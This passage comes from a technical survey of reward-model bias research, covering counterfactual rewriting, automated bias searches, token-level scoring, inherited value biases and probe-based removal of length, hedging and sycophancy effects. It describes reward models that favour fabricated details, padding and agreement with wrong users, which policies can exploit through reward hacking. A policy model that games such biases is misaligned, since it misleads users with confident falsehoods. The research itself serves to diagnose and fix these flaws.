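They also tested the method on a case where the right answer was known. Whether a film review begins with a vowel should not matter to a reward model, so they added typing errors to reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, which raised the score to −5.6, and then rewrote it again to begin with a vowel, which left the score unchanged. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated vowel effect of −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. As they misspelled more of the words, the single-rewrite estimate drifted further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

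The proof that double rewriting works assumes that unintended changes are equally likely in both directions of rewriting, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the target feature. The first assumption fails if the rewriter adds headings whenever it lengthens a text and removes them whenever it shortens one. The estimated effect of length would then include the effect of the headings, even after two rewrites.

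The finding on length is also narrow, because lengthening a text while changing nothing else mostly means padding it. Even if padding adds little to the score, a policy may still write longer and longer answers during training because the added content and formatting raise the score.

Double rewriting is cheap (about $60 for 25,000 film reviews), and researchers can use it to check whether a bias has been corrected. NCSOFT designed a reward model to correct several biases of an earlier one, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, including length bias. Reber and colleagues estimated that length bias had improved less than it had appeared to, and that the new model may have started to penalise complexity. Some features do not suit the method. When GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, the question did not return to neutral and asked about folding them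 so that they were "annoyingly the same size".

### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

Double rewriting can only test a feature that somebody has thought of. Fein and colleagues also start from features already suspected of causing bias, such as length, hedging and the position of an answer. Adversarial searches, some guided by disagreement between reward models, find unexpected errors, but they return individual responses, which are hard to turn into a general description. Wang and colleagues use language models to propose possible biases and describe them in words.

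They use two measurements for each feature A. The bias strength R(A) is the average reward difference between the versions with and without the feature. The win rate J(A) is the share of pairs in which a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature, counting ties as half. A feature is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, which means that the reward model favours it and the judge does not. The search has six steps:

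1. **Prompts.** The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging or requests to affirm a conspiracy theory, and a language model wrote user prompts for each. They kept the topics narrow because some preferences exist only there. On 512 mixed prompts, the reward model favoured just one of seven formatting features, bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists.
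2. **Hypotheses.** Six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then looked for features that were more common in the high-scoring answers. The researchers reversed the scores they showed it, so that it believed it was describing bad answers and would be more likely to name undesirable features. Merging similar proposals left 64 candidates.
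3. **Measurement.** GPT-5 mini added each feature to a sample of answers, which gave estimates of R(A) and J(A).
4. **Selection.** The search kept the candidates closest to the Pareto frontier. A candidate is on this frontier if no other has both a higher R(A) and a lower J(A). This avoids having to decide how many reward points a lower win rate is worth.
5. **Mutation.** A language model proposed four variations of each surviving candidate, and the search returned to step 3. Over five rounds it tested 320 candidates per topic.
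6. **Validation.** The finalists faced new prompts and three rewriters from different companies: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The researchers corrected the significance tests for the number of candidates, then removed duplicates and anything that people would not mind.

Wang and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (which they call Skywork-V2-8B), the leader on RewardBench 2. Their search produced 17 candidate biases from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 had statistically significant effects for both the reward model and the judge. An effect counted only if it held with at least two of the three rewriters.

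The most surprising candidate bias was triple spaces between words, which the search found on prompts about political events and politicians. It took four steps, starting from a single answer that contained a typo.

| Round | Feature | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than normal from one word to the next | 0.91 | 0.22 |
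| 3 | Three spaces in place of each single one | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalised the first two features, so a search that stopped at the initial proposals would have missed this bias. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.41 predicts that 60 in 100 labellers would prefer the triple-spaced version. The judge preferred it in 3 of 100 cases. The reward model also favoured triple spacing for most of the other topics that called for conversational text.

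Invented details had a much larger effect. For questions about events that never happened, the search proposed adding a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. In one pair, the original answer said that it could not provide information about a newspaper's correction, and the rewritten version added a denial from an editor called Jane Doe. The researchers then wrote a more general feature by hand, which was to add specific, false details about the fictitious event. Adding these details raised the reward by an average of 2.52 ± 0.51. A difference of 2.52 corresponds to a predicted preference of 93% for the version with the false details, but the judge preferred that version in only 15.6% of pairs.

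This second bias is probably the more dangerous one in practice. Language models invent details without being asked, so best-of-n and reinforcement learning can select answers that contain them. Wang and colleagues suspect this bias helps explain an earlier finding by Wen and colleagues (2024) that RLHF can make answers more convincing to people without making them more accurate. In contrast, none of the answers the researchers checked had triple spaces, and a policy that never writes triple spaces cannot learn that they raise its reward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may not pick up every bias in its reward model.

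### What the search can miss

A bias here is a disagreement between the reward model and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the judge shares one of the reward model's bad preferences, J(A) rises above 0.5 and the search discards the feature. The search can also label a reasonable feature a bias because the judge rates it poorly. The 17 candidates include brief explanations of technical terms and, for believers in a conspiracy theory, advice to see a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, because the biases they print look clearly undesirable. That is convincing for triple spaces and invented quotations, but less so for the explanations and the mental health advice.

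The rewrites could also introduce error. To save money, the researchers compared each rewrite with the original answer instead of a second rewrite, so unintended changes do not cancel as they do in RATE. They told the rewriters not to correct mistakes, and using three rewriters should expose the quirks of any one of them. An accidental improvement would also tend to raise both J(A) and R(A), which makes a false alarm less likely. GPT-5 mini found the intended feature in at least 91% of the rewrites for 16 of the 17 candidates, and in 77% for the other, but it was also one of the three rewriters, so some of the rewrites it checked were its own.

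To see what the hypothesis step overlooks, Wang and colleagues planted biases. They used the same model as both reward model and judge. When an answer had a chosen feature, such as an opening "Sure" or a bulleted list, they added a bonus to the reward model's score and subtracted the same amount from the judge's. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them. The language model could still propose the planted feature when the noise was large compared with the bonus. It succeeded most often when answers with and without the feature were both common in the sample. Each setting had only ten trials, and the test covered the first proposals but not the later rounds.

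A feature that the sampled answers never contain can only appear through mutation. With the number of candidates fixed at 320, five rounds gave better results than three, and three better than a single large batch. Each setting ran only once, so this ranking is tentative.

### Training a model to explain the scores

The search needs new rewrites for every candidate, and its results do not improve the next search. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of feedback to train a language model as an explainer. Given a prompt and two scored responses, the explainer names features that may account for the difference in score.

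The explainer first learns from 4,825 examples with explanations written by GPT-4o. It then proposes explanations for 4,000 pairs of responses, and another model tests each explanation by rewriting the responses. Adding the feature named in the explanation to the lower-scoring response should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its reward. DPO then trains the explainer to favour explanations that pass both tests over those that do not.

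The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed both tests on 300 new pairs, using a 4-billion-parameter explainer. The fixed list is an earlier method by Jiang and colleagues (2024), which chooses from features written in advance.

| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o | Explainer before feedback | Explainer after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 21.1 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 48.4 |
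| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1 | 35.0 | 27.1 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 42.9 |

Feedback helps, but more than half of the explanations still fail. The tests are also lenient, since any change in the right direction counts, however small. If each reward moved up or down at random, 25% of explanations would pass both tests.

Requiring success in both directions gives some of the protection of double rewriting, because a rewriter that always tidies the text makes the first test easier to pass but the second one harder. It doesn't help when adding the feature also changes something else. One prompt in the paper is "Why can cattle fly?", and the proposed explanation is that the reward model gives higher rewards to responses that answer directly before giving any context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker response raised its reward from 0.30 to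 3.03. But that response was muddled about whether cattle have wings, so the new sentence also made it more accurate. The second test, which moved the correct statement from the start of the better response to the end, was cleaner, and the reward fell from 7.06 to 5.75.

To find biases, He and colleagues kept only explanations that passed both tests and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human label. Human preferences therefore do the work that Claude does in Wang and colleagues' search. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six candidate biases:

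- padding that repeats the same content;
- polished or technical wording;
- restating the user's own details;
- covering neighbouring topics that the user did not ask about;
- more assertive phrasing;
- precise statements of uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence", that make an answer look well calibrated.

Another of their examples shows that presentation can outweigh content. RM-Mistral-7B gave a reward of 4.8 to a step-by-step solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 that ended in v = 24, and 2.4 to a bare answer of v = 4. Both answers are wrong, since v is −1. Removing the steps from the first response lowered its reward by 3.6.

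He and colleagues then used the biases to repair the reward models. They added a bias to the rejected response in existing preference pairs and kept the pairs in which the preferred response was still better. They fine-tuned each reward model on 528 to 811 of these pairs and an equal number of ordinary ones. They fine-tuned a control model on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench both test resistance to superficial features.

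| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

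On RewardHackBench, more than half of each improvement came from extra training on ordinary pairs. The targeted pairs made more difference on JudgeBiasBench, except for the Skywork model, which hardly changed on either benchmark. On JudgeBench, a general test, FsfairX gained 1.7 points and RM-Mistral lost 1.3. Like other benchmark results, these gains do not show that a policy trained with the repaired reward model would be better.

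### Edits that need no rewriter

A program can add some simple features exactly, which avoids the problem of imperfect rewrites. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put a short statement of identity, such as "I am a woman.", in front of a response and left the rest unchanged. They trained most of their reward models on pairs of Reddit comments, using upvotes to decide which comment was better. Unlike a standard reward model, theirs took both responses as input together, once in each order, and the higher of the two scores decided the winner.

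Their first measurement, auto-influence, compares a response with itself under two different prefixes. An unbiased reward model would choose each version half the time. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice preferred "I am a woman." to no prefix in 98.8% of comparisons, "I am a man." in 90.5%, and "I am black." in 99.4%.

These win rates don't show how large the preference is, because a tiny but consistent difference in score would produce the same figures. The second measurement, cross-influence, is the change in accuracy when the better and worse responses are given different prefixes. The legal-advice model was 79% accurate without prefixes. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse response alone lowered this by 18 points, and adding it to the better response alone raised it by 9. On a forum about human resources, accuracy fell to 47%, worse than guessing, when the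 better response began "I am a man." and the worse one "I am a woman."

In the legal-advice tests, even a response with the prefix "I am a man." beat one with no prefix 93% of the time, so part of the effect seems to be a preference for any personal statement. By contrast, reward models trained on Anthropic's preference data, in which language models wrote the responses, generally preferred responses without a gender prefix.

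Kumar and colleagues trace the bias mainly to the preference data. The base models differed in which prefixes they preferred, but after training on the Reddit comments they consistently favoured "I am a woman." and "I am black." over the alternatives. The researchers then added three copies of each training pair, with randomly chosen prefixes and the original label. This greatly reduced the effect of prefixes on accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy only a little. Training with gender prefixes also reduced the effect of race prefixes, and vice versa, but not as much as training with the matching kind did. Real users seldom write such prefixes, and Kumar and colleagues present them as a diagnostic. They note that similar information could reach a deployed model through a user profile or an earlier message.

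*reWordBench* (2025) makes controlled edits to inputs throughout the first RewardBench that should preserve their meaning or at least the ranking of the responses. Some edits apply only to code, mathematics or safety prompts. All the top reward models on RewardBench proved brittle, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the drops in accuracy as large even for minor edits. A high score on the original benchmark thus depends partly on its exact wording. The size of the drops is less certain, because machine-learning models wrote some of the edited inputs, including the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a small number by hand.

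*reWordBench* also trained reward models with a regularisation term added to the loss to discourage this sensitivity. These models gave more consistent scores under rewording. When they were used for alignment, language-model judges rated the outputs as better.

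## Scoring every token, and what reward models inherit from their base models

Counterfactual pairs require someone to propose a feature and write both versions. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) avoids both steps by studying answers one token long. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a piece of code. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for Google's Gemma 2, so a reward model can score every possible one-token answer to a question.

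Their main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They called the highest-scoring answers optimal tokens and the lowest-scoring ones pessimal tokens. All the answers share one prompt, so their scores are comparable.

### What ten reward models put first and last

Christian and colleagues studied ten openly available reward models from the first RewardBench leaderboard. The models have 2 to 27 billion parameters. Six are built on Llama 3 models and four on Gemma 2. The table gives some of the highest and lowest scores from two of them, both from the same developer.

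| | GRM-Gemma2-2B | GRM-Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top | "LOVE" (4.59), "felicity" (4.47), "sonder" (4.22), "HOPE" (4.16) | "freedom" (3.36), "LOVE" (3.25), "LIFE" (3.20), "imagination" (2.84) |
| Near the bottom | words for rape, racial slurs, "Hitler" (−9.56), "murderers" (−9.50) | ".assertFalse" (−11.44), "homosexuals" (−11.31), "jihadists" (−11.06) |

("Sonder", coined by the writer John Koenig in 2012, means the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.) The Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of program code, which Christian and colleagues take as a sign of training for helpfulness. They take the Gemma-based model's low scores for violent and abusive words as a sign of training for harmlessness.

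To compare the reward models with people, they used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two Wikipedia topics and choose which they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users on 7,530 topics. The reward models scored the same topics as answers to a similar question about the greatest thing, person or concept. Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings, averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the users. Ignoring ties, this means two reward models put a random pair of topics in the same order about 78% of the time, while a reward model and the users did so about 65% of the time. Five of the ten reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first.

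Models placed higher on the leaderboard did not match the users more closely. By another rank correlation, Spearman's ρ, the highest-placed of the ten models matched the users least (0.29), and GRM-Llama3.2-3B, in 19th place, matched them best (0.54). The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures with the topics, so there was no reason to expect a perfect match.

### Asking for the worst thing

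The researchers also asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever, and compared the scores with a list of words rated for sentiment from −5 to 5. For "best", positive words scored higher, and in nine of the ten models the score changed more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. For "worst", negative words scored higher, and in five models the score changed more steeply among negative words. The reward models thus distinguish more sharply among plausible answers than among implausible ones, which seems reasonable for a question with few good answers.

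Christian and colleagues worry that asking labellers which response is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models insensitive to differences between bad responses. They did not test this, and when there are only two responses, choosing the better one also identifies the worse.

Many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", so the two rankings were not exact opposites. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, perhaps because the base models were trained to predict likely text. After the researchers allowed for sentiment, this effect was statistically significant in eight of the ten models for "worst" but in only two for "best".

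### Identity groups

EloEverything's users ranked "Black people" about 200th of the 7,530 topics, but its average rank across the reward models was 6,591. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th among users and 5,913th among the models. Christian and colleagues suspect safety training is responsible, because rejected responses in preference data mention minority groups disproportionately often, and a reward model may learn to penalise the mention itself. Developers document their training data too poorly for anyone to trace a particular score back to it.

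The low scores are real but hard to interpret. "Black people" is a strange reply to a question about the greatest thing ever, and a reward model may treat it as a remark about race. How far the scores show a bias against particular groups depends on how the same models score "White people" or "heterosexuals" as replies to the same question. Context can also reverse the effect. The reward models that Kumar and colleagues trained on Reddit comments favoured responses that opened with "I am black."

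### From one token to a full response

The search covers every single-token response, which would be impossible for paragraphs. But reward models are trained on full responses, so a response of just "sonder" is unlike their training data, and most tokens are fragments that no policy would give as an answer.

Christian and colleagues tested slightly longer answers with greedy coordinate gradient, an existing algorithm for finding prompts that break a model's safety training. It starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the gradient of the score to propose the swaps. On GRM-Gemma2-2B, "LOVE" alone scored 4.6, but "LOVE" between two pairs of asterisks, the Markdown code for bold, scored 9.0. The asterisks added about 4.5 points, while the top-scoring word beat "miracle", more than twenty places down the list, by only 0.7. Ranking single words therefore misses effects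 much larger than the differences between words near the top of the list.

Longer searches produced ungrammatical strings that no fluent policy would write. One high-scoring answer to "What is the worst thing ever?" ended "This famous response WINS!" Among the lowest-scoring short answers, "Jews" appeared for both the greatest and the worst thing. A low score is the right result for the worst thing, so the pattern looks more like a general penalty for naming the group than hostility towards it. Such a penalty could still do harm, since a policy trained on it might avoid the word where it is appropriate.

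### Agency and communion

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two reward models in the table learned from the same preference data. Their base models are therefore a better explanation for their different scores than different training goals. The 2025 paper had already suggested that base models mattered, but its evidence was thin. Agreement between two reward models' rankings depended mostly on how close they were on the leaderboard (a regression weight of 0.69) and hardly on whether they shared a base model (0.05). Leaderboard position and base model also overlapped, because the top three models all used Gemma and the next six all used Llama.

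The later paper tests the idea on the same ten reward models, using lists of words that psychologists compiled to measure values. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion words concern relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The researchers wrote 27 versions of the question asking for the best thing and 27 of the one asking for the worst, then compared the median ranks of agency and communion words.

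The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to the positive questions than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions, as it should if the rankings reflect values. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

This preference is relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. They averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

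A second set of lists, for five moral themes, gave less consistent results. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between the families went in the same direction whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing, so it probably reflects something about the words other than how positively the models rate them.

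### Reading a reward from two language models

If the preference comes from the base models, it should appear in them before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. They found the same split in both the instruction-tuned versions and the raw pretrained models.

They then expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. In the exact solution for a KL penalty of weight λ, the optimised policy π₂ is the reference policy π₁ multiplied by e^(reward/λ) and rescaled. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

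implicit reward(x, y) = λ × [log π₂(y | x) − log π₁(y | x)] + C(x)

Under mild conditions this works for any two language models, even if neither was trained from the other. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

Used directly, the formula gives too much weight to rare tokens. Suppose that Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.6. The difference in log probability is 1.8. A scrap of code with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹ has a difference of 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore multiply the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

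weighted score = ½ (π₁ + π₂) × (log π₂ − log π₁)

"Freedom" now gets 0.63 and the scrap of code about 0.000000003. The weighted score picks out the differences that a user could notice, though it is no longer the reward that would turn one model into the other. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience", and the weighted score ranked those ten words highest.

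In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B on the original question, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score among the 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above the asterisks for bold text. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size. Part of that growth may come from the weighting, because the more probability a model assigns to its top answer, the larger that answer's weight.

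### How much preference data it takes

The ten public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and kept everything else the same, including the Bradley-Terry loss and the two passes over the data. They trained on either 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

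On the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start of training. The Gemma-based model then raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model did the opposite. The rankings settled about a third of the way through, but part of the gap remained.

The source of the data made little difference, but the amount did. It took about 100,000 pairs to largely remove the gap, and two further results suggest that this is not a general threshold:

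- A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the Llama-based model remained at 106,000 pairs, and on the Skywork data it did not narrow at all.
- The two GRM models in the table still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developer had added a term to the loss that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences.

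The training method may matter too. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the base model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Full fine-tuning might erase more of the inheritance. The researchers also tracked the gap on only one question and didn't train a policy with the resulting reward models. The experiment is good evidence that the base model shapes a reward model's scores for short answers. We don't yet know whether a policy would pick up the difference, though reward models from different pretraining runs do disagree in ways that matter for ensembles.

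### Whose opinions the scores match

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven older reward models with survey answers to see which people share their preferences, which lists of agency and communion words do not show. One source was OpinionQA, which has 493 questions from Pew Research surveys in the United States, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Another was PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated language models.

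The reward model scores each answer choice c to a question q, and a softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of choice c = e^(r(q, c)) / sum of e^(r(q, c′)) over all choices c′

With two choices, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Alignment with a group is then the average over all questions of

1 − (distance between the model's shares and the group's shares) / (largest possible distance)

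so that 1 is a perfect match. For ordered choices, such as "very good" to "very bad", Elle used the Wasserstein distance, which counts how far the shares would have to move along the scale. For unordered choices she used the Jensen-Shannon distance.

On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.930 for a 7-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant to 0.732 for Beaver, a reward model from Peking University. Alignment varied much more between reward models than between demographic groups. But the ranking of groups by alignment was fairly stable across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. It was most stable for income groups (0.91) and almost random for US citizenship (0.05). The reward models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political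 views worst.

A reward model can have high alignment with a group without sharing its opinions. Suppose that 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a group choose the four answers on an ordered scale. A reward model that scores all four equally has an alignment of 0.83, while one that gives the group's most popular answer a 97% share and each of the others 1% has an alignment of only 0.69. The measure therefore gives higher values to reward models whose scores lie close together, which may explain part of the difference between OpenAssistant's model and Beaver. It could also give higher values to groups whose members disagree, since their answers are spread more evenly. This makes the stable order of the groups weaker evidence of shared values.

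Elle also tried to steer the reward models by adding a description of a demographic group to the prompt, such as "I was born as a female." This had little effect on alignment, and most reward models matched the group better without the description. The reward models showed no common pattern in tests of stereotypes. UltraRM and LLM-Blender preferred stereotyped sentences to anti-stereotyped ones, while Beaver and two of OpenAssistant's models showed little preference among stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and irrelevant sentences, which suggests that they had not understood the task. Elle ran the models in 2024, and newer ones may well behave differently.

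## Reading the activations: linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Tests on inputs and outputs can show that a reward model favours a feature, but not where in the network the preference sits or how to take it out. To find out, researchers examine the activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes on its way to a score. In a standard reward model the last of these vectors, h, has up to a few thousand entries, and the score is a weighted sum of them:

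r(x, y) = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

The weights w make up the reward head. Anything that influences the score must be present in h, but h also contains a lot of information that the reward head doesn't use.

### Finding a direction and removing it

A linear probe is a direction in activation space that tracks a chosen feature. The simplest way to get one is to collect activations for examples with the feature and examples without it, and subtract one average from the other:

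p = (average h with the feature − average h without it), rescaled to length 1

The product p · h then measures how strongly the feature is present in a response. To remove the feature, subtract that part of the activation:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

This operation is called projection. It leaves nothing along p and changes nothing in any direction at right angles to p.

Suppose activations have only two entries. Long answers average (4, 5) and short ones average (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the removal applied to two responses, with scores from two invented reward heads.

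| Response | h | h after removal | Score with w = (1, 1) | Score with w = (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | (2, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) | 3.0 before, 0.2 after | 1.0 before, 1.0 after |
| Long and wrong | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | 7.0 before, 0.0 after | 0.0 before, 0.0 after |

With the first head, the long wrong answer wins by 4 points before the removal and loses by 0.2 after it. With the second head, nothing changes. In general the removal changes the score by

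−(p · h) × (w · p)

The first factor is the amount of the feature in the response, and the second is the reward head's weight on that direction. In the example, w · p is 1.4 for the first head and 0 for the second. The probe detects length equally well in both cases because it doesn't use w. Detecting a feature therefore doesn't prove that the score depends on it, but removing the feature tests whether it does.

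Removing p deletes everything that lies along it, including useful information correlated with the feature, and misses any part of the feature that lies along other directions. But it takes very little compute. With a linear reward head, removing p from every activation gives the same scores as subtracting (w · p) p from w once, so a developer can build the correction into the weights.

### Length, hedging and position

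Fein and colleagues applied this method to five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

They tested for length bias on grade-school maths problems, where a solution can be longer without being less correct. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 100 solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one wrong solution (184 words). The model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is the original or the expanded version. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the correct solution scored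 higher.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer: before / after removal | Verbose correct answer: before / after removal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5 / 45.8 | 83.7 / 46.6 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 / 78.9 | 67.5 / 75.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 84.9 / 84.5 | 71.0 / 81.4 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 / 81.9 | 56.2 / 75.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 / 75.3 | 67.7 / 69.8 |

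The DeBERTa model favours longer answers. It performs at chance when the answers are of similar length, and its 84% accuracy on verbose answers comes from length alone, since the removal returns it to chance. The four newer models penalise verbosity and lose between 7 and 25 points on the longer answers. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers curated to stop reward models from favouring length. The removal recovers most of the loss for three of the four, but only 2 points for the Skywork model built on Llama, a change within the noise.

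Some of the penalty may be justified, because the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the long versions could have added mistakes or made the answers less clear. The probe comes from the same contrast between long and short answers, so it would also pick up those flaws.

The correction also worked in best-of-n sampling, though its effects were modest. With 64 answers to each new maths problem, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of selected answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Open-ended prompts required a new probe built from similar prompts. It reduced the correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved the length-adjusted quality of the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

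The hedging test compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". A sensible reward model would rank a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five reward models instead preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 9 points for the DeBERTa model to 31 for the smallest Skywork model. After removal, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

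Before the removal, on a set of general questions with plausible wrong answers, the leading Skywork model scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged one 99% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, and 87% of the time when it had not. After the removal, the figures were 74% and 23%. Whether the model favored hedging now depended much more on whether it had ranked the answers correctly, which is what a developer would want.

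Fully removing a direction can also make a reward model worse. In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well the label the reward model scored highest correlated with its accuracy. For the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B, fully removing the directions for the three labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the leading model, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half of each component left it unchanged. The confidence directions in that model evidently carried information about correctness.

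Of the three biases that projection reduced, position bias showed the weakest improvement. The researchers moved the correct choice in a multiple-choice question through positions A to D and recorded how much accuracy varied. On maths questions, the standard deviation across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for the DeBERTa model, but only from 17.2 to 16.0 for the smallest Skywork model, and not at all for the leading one. Fein and colleagues group position with length and hedging as biases that projection can reduce, which overstates the results for the newer reward models.

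None of these removals reduced general accuracy much. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any removal, 69.3% after removing length or position, 70.1% after removing hedging, and 69.3% after removing several directions together. No reward model lost more than 2.3 points. These small measured losses are better evidence that the removals do little harm than the formal test, which only rules out a loss of 5 points or more, about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard.

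### Where one direction is not enough

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user who is wrong. The researchers added the hint "I think the answer is …" only to questions whose answers the reward model ranked correctly without it. When the hint was wrong, the reward models favored the user's answer in between 24% (Skywork on Qwen3-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. The Allen Institute model did so in 58% of cases, though it is nearly as accurate as the Skywork models.

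Removing an agreement direction did not fix this. On one collection of reasoning tasks, removal cut the rate at which the Skywork model on Qwen3-8B followed wrong hints from 37% to 16%. But it also cut the rate at which the model followed correct hints, on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 57% to 17%. On maths, the Allen Institute model followed wrong hints more often after removal (89%, up from 76%) and correct hints much less often (28%, down from 96%). The same direction seems to carry both harmful and helpful agreement, so projecting it out cannot remove only the harmful kind.

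Fein and colleagues also report that reward models are sensitive to the style of particular language models, a bias nobody had measured in this form. For each of 4,800 responses, they compared its probability under one language model with the median under nine others, then correlated the result with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for every reward model they reached 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models. The researchers estimate that style is associated with about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average and 4 to 16% in the strongest cases.

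This is weaker evidence than the removal tests, since a response typical of a good language model may score well because it is good. They argue that no single direction can remove the effect, because style is hard to separate from content and has several sources. They also warn that features in preference data are correlated, so suppressing one bias may push the reward model towards another.

### Holding neurons at their usual value

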